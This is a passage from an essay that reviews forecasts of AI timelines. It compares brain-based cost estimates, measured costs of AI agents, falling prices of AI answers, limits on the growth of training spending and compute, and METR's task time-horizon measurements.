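The 60% estimate for algorithms partly reflected investors' years of disappointment with driverless cars, so Waymo's later success is a reason to raise it. The 40% estimate for learning reflects how people acquire skills. An AI chef that bakes soufflés one at a time, adjusting the recipe after each, learns no faster than a human chef. If most jobs had to be learned this way, training an AI for skilled work could take 20 or 30 years, however fast its chips were.

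The cost step has the lowest chance of all. If it were certain to succeed, the final answer would be 2.5%.

### From a brain to an hourly wage

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. Their estimate is higher partly because other researchers had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single nerve cell, which suggests that each cell does far more calculation than simpler estimates assume. They also argued that a cell calculates whether to fire perhaps 100 times a second, while Cotra had counted only the roughly one time a second that it does fire.

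They then needed a price for computation. In 2023 an H100 chip delivered about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP a second, and they assumed that a very large customer could rent one for $2.50 an hour. A dollar an hour therefore bought 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Dividing the computation a system needs by the amount a dollar buys gives its hourly wage:

| FLOP a second needed | Compared with a brain | 2023 chips | 10 times better | 100 times better | 1,000 times better |
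|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1/1,000 to 1/100 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1/100 to 1/10 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 |
| 10²⁰ | 1/10 to 1 | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 |
| 10²¹ | 1 to 10 | $2.5 million | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 |

A system that needs 10¹⁷ FLOP a second would cost $2.50 an hour to run on chips that deliver 100 times as much computing per dollar as those of 2023. With such chips, a dollar an hour buys 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, and 10¹⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁶) = 2.5.

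To turn the table into a probability, they assigned a chance to each column and row. The price-performance of chips had been improving by about 27% a year, which would make it roughly 38 times better over the 15 years they allowed. They gave a 50% chance to a tenfold improvement, 40% to a hundredfold one and only 8% to anything larger. They were much less sure how much computation human-level AI needs, so they gave 10% to each of ten possibilities, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more. The cell in the example therefore has a 4% chance (10% × 40%), and all the cells below $25 add up to 16%.

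The 16% total leaves out the cells that come to exactly $25, and including them would raise it to 26%. Leaving them out is reasonable, since the $25 also has to pay for training and robots, but the 10-point difference shows how coarse the estimate is. Nearly all of the 16% comes from systems that need a thousandth of a brain's computation or less. Better chips alone could not close the gap, since the electricity for a system running at 10²¹ FLOP a second would cost about $100,000 an hour. But with Cotra's figure for the brain, the same method gives a cost of $2.50 an hour on 2023 chips.

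### Chips and power for a tenth of the world's work

Cheap AI would not transform the economy if there were very little of it. In the paper's scenario, AI does a tenth of the world's paid work, or about a trillion hours a year, on chips 100 times better than the H100. Manufacturers cut chips from discs of silicon called wafers, with about 50 large AI chips on each. Running the AI would take between 300,000 and 30 million wafers, and training it might take as many as a billion. In 2022 the world made about 2 million of the most advanced wafers.

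The paper gives equal weight to seven scenarios, from under 100,000 wafers to over a billion, and estimates the chance of meeting each. The middle scenario requires 10 million wafers over five years, equal to the entire 2022 output each year, plus 100 large power plants. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of producing enough wafers at 50% and of building enough plants at 67%, or 34% for both. Their estimates range from almost certain success in the smallest scenarios to almost certain failure in the largest, and average 46%.

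Chip production has grown quickly since early 2023, when Nvidia's output was estimated at the equivalent of about a million A100 chips a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 AI chips called TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, which are faster than A100s.

### Problems with the product and with the brain

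Multiplying many probabilities almost always gives a small number. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all succeeding. The result is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, but people find that hard to imagine and tend to guess too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves mention a famous case from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump even odds at each of six hurdles to the Republican nomination, and so a chance of about 2%. But a candidate who had already cleared five hurdles would have had much better than even odds at the sixth.

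They replied that they had adjusted for this, for instance by assuming that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today. They also applied the method to 2100 and got 41%, so it doesn't always produce tiny numbers. That is a fair answer to the general complaint, but the step for chips and power still seems to contain the mistake. Three of its seven scenarios need 100 million wafers or more. At 50 chips a wafer and $2.50 an hour for each chip, 100 million wafers would cost about $110 trillion a year to rent, or $110 for each hour of work. Yet this step is supposed to assume that AI already works for less than $25 an hour. Without those three scenarios, the step's probability rises from 46% to 79%.

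Correcting that step raises the final estimate only to 0.7%. Also removing the step for robots, which intellectual work doesn't need, brings it to 1.1%. Raising it much further requires changing several steps at once, and the 16% for cost is the most doubtful of them.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can also leave out alternative routes. The paper tries to avoid this by describing each step in general terms, without assuming a particular algorithm. But it bases its cost estimate for AI on the brain, and an AI may not need to do everything a brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept part of this objection. An AI in a call centre needs no sense of smell or athletic reflexes, and a computer can do arithmetic with a few thousand transistors while a person uses billions of nerve cells. They also note that engineers still struggle to match muscles or photosynthesis, so the first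 human-level systems might be less efficient than brains. They give ten possibilities equal weight, which is an honest way to express ignorance, but there is now some evidence to use instead.

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. A hypothetical model that used a trillion parameters and wrote 100 tokens a second would need 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, or 1/500,000 of the paper's lower figure for the brain. At the paper's 2023 price, that would cost 50 cents an hour. Real services cost more, because chips spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating, and because an agent may run many copies of a model at once. A human-level model may also need to be larger than today's. Even so, a system could use 50 times as much computation as this example before it cost $25 an hour at that price. Systems this far below the brain's computing power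 should be given a higher probability than the 10% that the paper gave its lowest category.

### What AI work costs now

Actual prices are a better guide than estimates based on the brain, though they cover only work that AI can already do. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether AI was managing longer tasks only because companies were spending more on each one. He noted that over seven years models had grown 4,000-fold and the tokens they produced per task had grown about 100,000-fold. Better methods and chips had offset some of the added cost, but nobody had published the net effect.

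He defined an AI's hourly cost as the price of having it complete a task at the limit of its ability, divided by the hours a skilled person would need to do it. If the tasks AI can complete become three times longer each year and their price also triples, its hourly cost stays at the same fraction of a human wage. If the price rises faster than that, the best AI still shows what is possible but becomes increasingly impractical to use in place of human workers.

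Ord read the costs off a chart that METR had published for several models and for human software engineers, who cost about $120 an hour. At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents an hour, for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. They cost far more near the limits of their ability, where Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour and o3 to $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much, roughly $240 instead of $10. GPT-5 also failed half the time on the two-hour tasks.

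He concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. But the chart covered only a few models, and METR had estimated some of OpenAI's prices from those of an older model, so the true costs may have been several times lower. The chart also compared models by the length of the tasks they could do rather than by release date, so it is weak evidence of a trend over time.

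Redwood Research's 2026 analysis of METR's tasks is much more favourable, finding that successful AI work cost about 3% as much as human work and that the ratio stayed steady. At Ord's wage for an engineer, 3% would be $3.60 an hour.

Most of the difference probably comes from which tasks each analysis counts. Ord looked at the hardest tasks a model could do, where heavy spending adds little ability. A model also succeeds at many easier tasks, which cost much less. A steady 3% is compatible with exponential growth in the cost of a whole task, because a task that takes a person ten times as long would also cost ten times as much to do with AI. It conflicts only with Ord's stronger conclusion that AI is becoming more expensive relative to people. Redwood's result is better evidence on that point for work AI can already do, because Ord relied on a single chart with uncertain prices. Neither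 figure includes the time an employer would spend checking the work, which for some jobs could cost more than the AI.

### Cheaper answers on dearer chips

Meanwhile, the price of any fixed level of ability has fallen sharply. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on an exam of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

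Prices fell 75-fold a year when an ability was new, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. One possible explanation is that a company can charge a premium for an ability until its competitors catch up.

These tests consist of short questions and puzzles, so the price of a long job may not fall as quickly. One reader, Nils Lehr, commented that AI companies were selling at a loss, in which case investors are paying for part of the fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year, and finds that much of the progress at the frontier came from models that cost more to run.

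Rents have risen for other chips as well as the H100. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites data from the research firm Silicon Data that put the H100's rent at nearly $3 an hour in August 2026. Rent for the newer B200 rose from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that show rises of 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200. The sources disagree widely about the B200, but both show rents rising, even for the six-year-old A100, although chips normally lose value as they age.

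The price of an answer depends on both chip rent and the chip time the answer takes, so answers can get cheaper while rents rise. If the rent rises by half and the price of an answer still falls 13-fold, the answer must use about a twentieth of the chip time it did before. Better models and software account for much of that reduction. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because the raw measure leaves out improvements in memory and in the connections between chips.

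Cheaper AI answers can also raise the cost of renting chips. In an essay on DeepSeek's efficient models, Epoch AI argued that better methods make large training runs more worthwhile and let customers use AI for more kinds of work, so total spending on chips rises. That rise could be temporary if AI remained a tool for a limited range of tasks. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of American GDP by 2000 as they became cheaper, then fell as a share of the economy once most people had what they needed. If AI could replace workers in general, the market would be far larger, since wages make up about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%.

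Ord's costs are consistent with this too, because he priced the longest tasks a new model could do, while Roodman and Bye tracked the price of an ability after it had appeared. GPT-5's two-hour task cost about $240, the same as two hours of an engineer's time. If its price then fell 13-fold a year, the task would cost $18 a year later. If the price fell only about threefold, a rate that *The Price of Progress* cites for one set of competition mathematics problems, it would cost about $75. Meanwhile, companies would again be spending heavily on the next, longer tasks.

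Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right to be cautious about hardware. In August 2026 an H100 still cost more to rent than the $2.50 an hour they had assumed, although part of that rent is extra profit for owners while chips are scarce. They thought large savings from software were possible but unlikely, yet those savings have been enormous for tasks that AI can already do.

If the same happened with human-level AI, a system that cost $1,000 an hour at first would fall to $25 in about a year and a half at the 13-fold rate, or in just over three years at the threefold rate. Companies would still need a reason to pay the higher price first, and some would have one, because an AI that could speed up research or find a valuable drug might be worth $1,000 an hour even if it was too expensive to use for accounting.

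## Four calculations of when spending must stop growing

The price of what AI can already do keeps falling, but the cost of training the next model has risen much faster than the economy. That can't continue forever, and several people have tried to work out when it must stop. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long the compute in the largest training runs could keep growing as it had since 2012. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended the same trend until a single run would cost as much as US GDP. Two later forecasts started from the much higher spending of 2025. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, asked when nobody would fund the next cluster, while Edelman and Ho (2025) of Epoch AI expected construction times to slow growth before then.

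| Forecast | What grows | Limit | When growth must slow | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | Compute in the largest run, 11-fold a year | $20 billion for a company, $200 billion for the US government | 2022–2024 | Growth slowed to about 5-fold, with costs far below either limit |
| Lohn and Musser | Compute in the largest run, 11.5-fold a year | US GDP | By 2024, and certainly before 2026 | Growth slowed early, but spending kept rising |
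| Nesov | Cost of the largest training system, 2.35-fold a year | Between $140 billion and $770 billion | About 2029 | Systems of the expected size for 2026 exist |
| Edelman and Ho | One company's stock of compute, 2.2-fold a year | Construction times | Gradually, from 2025 | OpenAI's spending on compute roughly tripled in a year |

All four could come true without any funder withdrawing.

### The trend that OpenAI measured

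In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels photographs, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It had doubled about every three and a half months.

Ryan Carey wanted to know how long anyone could afford this. Computation was getting ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years, which was far too slow to make up for runs that grew tenfold in less than one. By his reckoning, the cost of the largest run rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost roughly $10 million, including trial runs. He supposed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about what Amazon and Google each spent on all their research and development in a year. The US government might go to $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, which is roughly what the whole Manhattan Project cost relative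 to one year's output. The wait is then:

years = log₁₀(limit ÷ $10 million) × years per tenfold increase

This gives 3.7 to 4.6 years for a company and 4.9 to 6 years for the government. Companies would fall behind the trend by early 2023 at the latest, and the government by mid-2024. Carey made a small error in combining the two growth rates, and correcting it shortens each period by three to six months. If specialised chips made computation a further 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. It could continue for much more than a decade only if the economy itself grew tenfold a year.

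OpenAI's Greg Brockman had just told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing kinds of hardware. Carey's calculation correctly suggested that this was unlikely.

But Carey didn't conclude that human-level AI was unaffordable, because he calculated that before the trend had to end, it would pass the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. That is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the median of the estimates he used. He expected training runs to reach this size within three and a half years if the trend held, but they took about seven to reach roughly that much compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run whose size it knows, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 was still well short of human level, but this doesn't contradict Carey, because he had assumed an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person.

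### A training run that costs as much as the US economy

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, re-examined the trend when it was about ten years old. They used OpenAI's later figure of a doubling every 3.4 months and the price of renting Google's AI chips. At that price, a petaFLOPS-day, the work done in a day by a machine running 10¹⁵ operations a second, cost about $450. On the trend, a run at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. If the trend continued, the cost of a run would go on to exceed those of a succession of great projects.

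| Project | Cost | When one training run would match it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | All US output for a year | June 2026 |

Lohn and Musser's figure for Apollo, 2.2% of GDP, is too high, since NASA's whole budget peaked at about 0.8%. Correcting it makes the date only five months earlier, because the cost of a run doubles so quickly. For the same reason, cheaper hardware delays the date only slightly. A run would cost as much as US GDP in November 2026 instead of June 2026 if the computation a dollar buys doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

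They also checked whether there would be enough chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. By December 2025, a training run on the trend line would have needed every chip in every cloud data centre for three years. They admitted that the estimate was rough, but even with ten times as many chips, the supply would run out only a year later. A third difficulty was that the largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Developers had to split them across hundreds, and the chips could spend a lot of time waiting for one another's results.

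Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might have broken already. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, when the trend implied 20,000. They also estimated the compute for individual models well. They put the training of a hypothetical GPT-4, 100 times larger than GPT-3, at 450,000 petaFLOPS-days or more, and the real GPT-4 took about 230,000.

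### The doubling slowed and the bills kept rising

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. To match the older trend of doubling every 3.4 months, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, would have needed about 900 times as much training compute.

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the final training run for models among the ten largest of their time had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2 to 3.1. They counted the hardware value each run used up, plus 23% for the network connecting the chips, plus electricity. When they used cloud rental prices instead, they got 2.5-fold. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), they expected the largest runs to cost over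 $1 billion by 2027.

More recent estimates differ. Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year, which fits its other figures, since 3.5 times the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chips is close to the fivefold growth in compute. But in *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the most expensive run in Epoch AI's own database as of July 2026 cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, which is roughly a doubling each year. The database may lack the most expensive runs, because there is little data on closed models released after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

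The assumed growth rate matters much more now than it did in Lohn and Musser's calculation. The table repeats that calculation starting in 2026, assuming that the largest run costs $800 million that year and that US GDP stays at $30 trillion.

| Yearly growth in the cost of a run | About when it reaches 1% of GDP | About when it reaches all of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5-fold, the 2018 trend at constant prices | 2028 | 2030 |
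| 3.5-fold, Epoch AI's latest estimate | 2031 | 2034 |
| 2.4-fold, Cottier and colleagues' estimate | 2033 | 2038 |
| 2-fold, Poleg's chart | 2035 | 2041 |

Both early forecasts were right that compute couldn't keep growing elevenfold a year, but they provide little evidence about the funding argument, because growth slowed while the largest runs still cost a few million dollars and companies could have paid a thousand times more. The fast early growth probably depended on starting small. A laboratory that spends a few thousand dollars on an experiment can easily spend ten times as much on the next one, but once an experiment fills a data centre, a tenfold increase requires a new building.

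Lohn and Musser advised governments to invest more in researchers than in computing power, because they expected progress to depend increasingly on better methods and on models tailored to particular jobs. Methods improved quickly, but the leading companies also kept buying as much computing power as they could.

### Funding that levels off at $140 billion

By 2025, spending was high enough that a limit on funding had become a practical question. Vladimir Nesov estimated the cost of a complete training system, including the building, power supply and networking, which is much higher than the cost of a single training run.

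| Year | Chips | FLOP a second | Cost of the system | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | No figure | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | No figure | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | No figure | No figure | $770 billion | No figure |

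The 2026 row describes a site at Abilene, Texas, that was under construction for OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2026 the computing power of the largest system would grow about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Between 2024 and 2026 its cost would grow 2.35-fold a year. If costs kept growing at that rate from the Abilene site's, the largest system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and about $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 figure was just about plausible, but that the 2030 figure probably wasn't unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

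If funding stopped growing in 2028, the largest system would improve only as fast as chips got cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Computing power would have grown 2,000-fold in the six years since 2022. Growing 2,000-fold again would take much longer:

log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

So the second 2,000-fold increase would last until about 2050.

Nesov's readers disputed several of the inputs. One pointed out that Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make, and that competition would force its prices down once demand stopped growing. Nesov calculated that if 60% of a system's cost were avoidable profit, the same money would buy 2.5 times as much compute, which would save just under three of the 22 years. Google designs its own chips and already avoids much of that expense. If prices fell before 2028, more of the growth would happen this decade, and the slowdown afterwards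 would be sharper.

Another reader based the calculation on chip supply rather than demand. The compute in a training run depends on the performance per unit of chip area, the total chip area the world produces, and the share of it used in one run. The reader estimated that these are currently growing 1.35-fold, 1.65-fold and 1.5-fold a year, which together increase compute about 3.3-fold a year. The share used in a single run can't grow forever, so only the first two would keep growing in the long term, at perhaps 1.2-fold and 1.3-fold a year. Compute would then grow 1.56-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.

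Nesov reached nearly the same answer by assuming spending would grow 10% a year, and the two agreed that 2045 was plausible. He based this on the dot-com bubble. The largest telecommunications projects of about 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could spend around $80 billion a year, three or four times as much. He thought a bust in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level, was more likely than steady growth.

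One objection, if correct, would mean a longer wait. Chipmakers pay for research out of their sales, so if spending on chips levelled off, chips might stop improving so quickly. If price-performance improved 1.2-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 42 years. Nesov replied that price-performance had kept improving for decades while the technology behind it changed, and that he was using the historical rate as a starting point.

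Nesov also assumed that AI would run out of other ways to become valuable. He expected text to become scarce, since a training run on the 2028 system might ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest disclosed datasets held 36 to 40 trillion. He also saw no public evidence that training models to reason would work far beyond mathematics and coding. The shortage of text now looks less serious because, according to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, now uses most of the compute in training and produces new training data.

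### Each step takes longer to build

Yafah Edelman and her colleague Ho argued that growth would slow even if investors never reached a firm limit. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and a mistake on that scale would be ruinous. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expected investors to increase spending about tenfold at a time and look at the returns before going further. Lead times, the years between deciding on an investment and using what it buys, get longer as the investment grows:

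| What the company has to do | Size of the investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expand an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

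Edelman and Ho put OpenAI's spending on compute in 2025 at more than $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. But each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to lead times, which they thought would delay this to about 2035.

A five-year delay can build up over less than two tenfold steps, from $15 billion to $1 trillion, if investors wait for results every time they increase spending. If each round multiplies spending by 2.2 and adds a third of a year to the lead time, the extra wait is a third of a year in the first round, two-thirds in the second, and so on. After five rounds, the company has $770 billion of compute, and the extra waits add up to about five years.

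Edelman and Ho saw several ways they might be wrong. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though such projects usually take one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Better tests of AI's economic value might let investors judge a model before it reaches customers, and a government could order the work to go faster. The forecast also concerns a company's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the company devoted more of its chips to training.

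### What companies built and ordered in 2026

Nesov's forecast for 2026 was accurate. He predicted a system with the computing power of about 1.1 million H100 chips. In Epoch AI's list of large data centres, the Abilene site was due to reach 1 million in November, and according to the *Trends in AI* page, Colossus 2 in Memphis had already reached 1.5 million. The computing power of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure of 3.55.

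His 2028 system looks harder to deliver on time. It would match about 15 million H100s, while the largest site that Epoch AI expects by January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would match 3.7 million. If Hyperion follows Colossus 2 by 14 months, the computing power of the largest site will have doubled about every 11 months instead of every seven. Nesov had warned that he saw too few plans for sites of the necessary size, about 5 gigawatts, and thought they might arrive in 2029 to 2031. But a gigawatt site takes only about two years to build, so companies could still start some that would open in late 2028. They can also train one model across several sites.

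A lack of money is not yet the obvious reason for the shortfall. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI expected the hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large data centres, to spend over $1 trillion in 2027. That would pay for seven of Nesov's $140 billion systems, although the hyperscalers will divide it among many sites and customers.

Edelman and Ho were roughly right about how long construction takes, but OpenAI has grown faster than they assumed. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Brockman testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic has grown even faster. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

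The two companies could do this because they didn't wait to see whether each project succeeded before starting the next. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, and how lenders supplied most of that sum within months. A company can double its compute every year despite a two-year lead time if it places a larger order each year, before the previous site has opened. This adds risk, because the company may have committed to two or three increases before it learns whether the first one paid off.

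But it is too early to reject the forecast. Its longest delays come from new chip factories, which matter only when one company's investment reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Growth across the industry has also slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold per year after that. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next chips.

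### By 2030 or slower

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute, which can't continue for long. They had 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year from a 20% share while the world's supply grows threefold, they will have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then mean more than doubling the industry's capital expenditure each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of the world's current output.

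*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) makes a similar calculation for the companies' fundraising, with even more extreme results. It found that the total capital raised by OpenAI was growing 2.2-fold a year, Anthropic's 3.5-fold and xAI's 3.3-fold. If these rates continued, by July 2027 the three would have raised the equivalent of 65% of all the venture capital under management in the United States, and by July 2033 more than the wealth of the whole world. Heninger calls this reckless extrapolation, and the companies have already turned to lenders and government investment funds as well as venture capital. But unless AI creates a lot of new wealth, the trend has to end before 2033.

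Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours concludes from limits like these that compute and the number of AI researchers can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. By then, either AI will bring in enough revenue and do enough of the research to sustain its own progress, or progress will slow. He expects this to be settled between 2028 and 2032, and thinks that if AI can't contribute to AI research by then, the chance that it will start to in any given later year will be much lower.

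The chip shortage he expects to matter more than money begins with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. For years TSMC could make more of them by using capacity that had gone to phone chips. AI now takes about half of its most advanced capacity, so after one more doubling TSMC will need new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Even if ASML produces as many machines as it can, chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improved by 30% a year, compute would grow about 1.56-fold a year, the same rate that Nesov's reader reached.

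Electricity could also limit growth. AI chips may use 4% or more of American electricity by 2028, so a tenfold increase would take 40%. Todd thinks this is possible because power is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price. TSMC might also build new capacity much faster if revenue were very high. It has spent only $150 billion on new capacity in five years, far less than AI companies plan to spend.

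Todd argues convincingly that growth will have to slow, but not that it will slow in 2030. Carey expected the limit within ten years, and Lohn and Musser within three. Growth turned out slower than they had assumed, which pushed those limits further into the future. Todd gives roughly a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives within the next few years, 30% that it arrives later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including decades of slower progress. He adds that these numbers can easily shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

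Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on a 2025 book about superhuman AI, doubt that shortages of data, power or money will stop the work. In *Won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, they point out that a person runs on about 100 watts and learns from far less data than a language model does. They conclude that general intelligence can't require anything like the resources companies use now, and that a shortage would delay companies only until somebody found a more efficient method. The human brain shows that such a method is possible, but not how long researchers will need to find one.

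They also argue that another AI winter is unlikely, because earlier ones came when public funders grew tired of paying for research without results, while private investors now fund products that sell. But private investors also pulled out of expert systems in the 1980s and out of most driverless-car projects.

Their point about efficiency is stronger. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Together with cheaper chips, that would still raise effective compute about fourfold a year on a flat budget, compared with 12-fold recently. But Todd expects better methods to come more slowly once compute stops growing so fast.

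## What slower spending would do to progress: a model built on OpenAI's plans

If the growth of compute slows, better methods will probably arrive more slowly too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated that halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, some milestones would then arrive years late. This result depends on the assumption that compute, rather than researchers, limits progress. AI that does AI research could make that assumption wrong.

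### How METR measures the length of a task

METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to carry out a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve reaches 50%. The horizon measures how hard the work is, not how long the AI spends on it, since AI usually finishes several times faster than a person. Success rates can vary widely among tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third.

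Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 to 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

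METR first estimated that the longest time horizon of any AI model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the new results gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* projects that AI will be able to complete month-long tasks by mid-2027 if the recent pace continues.

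METR has since run short of tasks that the best models fail. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. It has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take them eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

Task length in minutes may not be an even scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model whose time horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 probably comes from the scale.

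In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some measures but did worse where the work needed judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Naam adds that on real work inside OpenAI, the 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than one would expect from METR's trend. A model with a month-long time horizon could do clearly specified month-long software jobs about half the time, which is far short of human-level AI.

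### From compute to time horizon

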